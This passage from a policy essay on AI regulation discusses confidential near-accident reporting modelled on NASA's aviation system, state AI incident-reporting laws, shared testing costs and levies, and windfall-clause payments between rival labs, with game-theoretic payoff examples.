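American aviation has had a confidential system for reporting safety problems since 1975. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others can report near-collisions and other hazards to NASA instead of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which could punish them. According to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), NASA removes all identifying details and returns the slip with the reporter's name without keeping a copy. It publishes its findings and passes on urgent warnings promptly. The FAA says NASA has never breached this confidentiality.

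The FAA also gives limited immunity to people who file reports. It won't use a report to punish anyone, but it can still act if it learns of a violation another way. Even then, it will waive the fine or suspension if the violation was inadvertent, the person has had no recorded violation for five years, and they filed a report within ten days of the violation or of when they should have known about it. The waiver doesn't cover accidents, crimes or incompetence. NASA tells people not to send it reports of accidents or crimes, and forwards any that arrive to the responsible agencies with the names attached.

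The state AI laws require reports of serious accidents but not of most near-accidents, and the reports need little detail. According to Counsel Stack's copy of the California statute, a report must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use of the model, and a "short and plain statement" of the incident. Firms therefore reveal few secrets in these reports, but their rivals also learn little from them.

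California and Illinois both keep incident reports out of their public records, but the Illinois law offers no immunity. Developers there must report to the state's emergency agency and to the Attorney General, the only official who can sue them for penalties. An incident isn't itself a violation, but a report may reveal one by showing that the developer broke its own safety framework. In the EU, developers send serious-incident reports to the European Commission through a confidential platform, but the Commission also enforces the law.

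A legislature could keep these duties for accidents and add a voluntary channel for reporting near-accidents, run by a technical body with no power to punish. In the earlier example, a lab that reports a near-accident loses 5 and each of its three rivals gains 4. Suppose that removing the lab's name from the report cuts its loss to 2 and each rival's gain to 3. The four labs together still gain 7, but the reporting lab has much less reason to stay silent. If the rivals compensated it for its loss, each would owe about 0.7 instead of 1.7.

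A lab's identity would be harder to hide than a pilot's, because there are so few frontier developers and a technical description may identify one. The conditions for a waiver would also have to change, because a company that runs many models could hardly go five years without a violation. The regulator might instead waive the penalty only for the first report of each kind of flaw. If it waived penalties for repeated or deliberate violations, labs could rely on prompt reporting instead of taking care to prevent them.

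### Sharing the cost of testing

Labs waste money if each builds its own version of the same test. Suppose half of the 2 units each lab spends on testing pays for test questions and attack methods that would work on any model. If the four labs shared the cost of one set, each would spend 1.25 instead of 2, and its expected gain from the rule would rise from 3 to 3.75. But a shared test has the same gaps for every lab, and labs may train their models to pass it. The regulator should therefore keep some questions secret, replace them often and let examiners try their own attacks.

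Illinois and New York already make large developers pay pro rata shares of the cost of administering their laws. California's law has no such charge, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The Illinois statute doesn't give a formula for the shares. Suppose the regulator costs $10 million a year to run and there are five developers, four with revenue of $50 billion each and one with $500 million. If they split the bill equally, the smallest pays $2 million. If they split it by revenue, the smallest pays about $25,000, and the regulator has the same budget.

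The Illinois levy doesn't pay for the audits. Each developer hires its own auditor, and the law forbids the developer to make payment depend on the result. But the auditor still knows that the developer may not rehire it next year if its report is harsh. If developers paid into a fund and the regulator assigned the auditors, small developers would pay less and auditors would have less reason to be lenient.

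Taxpayers could also pay for government evaluators. This is fair if the public receives most of the benefit, as in the example where outsiders gain 80 from a rule that costs the labs 16.8. It would help new developers that couldn't afford a test. But a later budget cut could bring back the queue, whereas a levy can grow with the number of models. Free tests also create some moral hazard, since a lab might submit careless work and let the government find the flaws. Charging for every test after the first would discourage that.

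### Sharing the winnings

A delayed lab may lose the whole race rather than a month's sales. In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a windfall clause, under which an AI company promises to give away part of its profits if they become enormous relative to the world economy. The money would go to humanity as a whole, so the original proposal wouldn't insure a lab that fell behind, but labs could adapt the idea by promising to pay one another.

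In the race between two labs described earlier, a lab that skips the tests while its rival runs them wins the whole market, worth 40, or 30 after its expected accident loss. Suppose the labs agree that whichever one wins the whole market will pay its rival 30% of the 40, or 12.

| | Rival tests | Rival skips |
|---|---|---|
| Lab tests | 20 | 12 |
| Lab skips | 18 | 10 |

Each lab now does better by testing, whatever its rival does. This holds for any share above a quarter, so the agreement removes the incentive to skip the tests as well as insuring the lab that falls behind.

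If the winner gave the 12 to charity instead, a lab that tested while its rival skipped would still get nothing. Both labs would test if each trusted the other to, but a lab that expected its rival to skip would skip too. A windfall clause with public beneficiaries therefore makes a promise to test easier to keep, but doesn't replace a compulsory rule.

Payments between rivals have drawbacks. A lab that gets 12 for losing has less reason to build a good product, and competition authorities would be suspicious of rivals that shared revenue. The labs would also have to sign before one of them had a clear lead, because a lab confident of winning would expect only to pay. Owning shares in a rival, as Google does in Anthropic, gives some of the same protection.

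### Which losses should stay with the firm

A firm should bear the losses it could have avoided with reasonable care, and give up profits it could earn only by endangering other people. The table applies this to the five kinds of loss. For a blocked release, the best protection is a test that the government publishes in advance and a detailed reason for any failure, neither of which Anthropic had in June 2026.

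| Loss | Instrument that fits it | What should stay with the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Shared tests, a levy based on revenue, lighter paperwork for small developers | The cost of making its own model safe |
| Delay | More testers, a short phase-in, part payment for false alarms and queues | Time spent repairing a flaw it could have found |
| Secrecy | Reports without names, audits on the firm's premises | Details that others need to prevent the same accident |
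| Reputation | A confidential channel for near-accidents, with limited immunity | Bad publicity from accidents and deliberate violations |
| Blocked release | A published test, written reasons, a fast retest, payment if the government can't support its claim of danger | Profits from a model too dangerous to sell |
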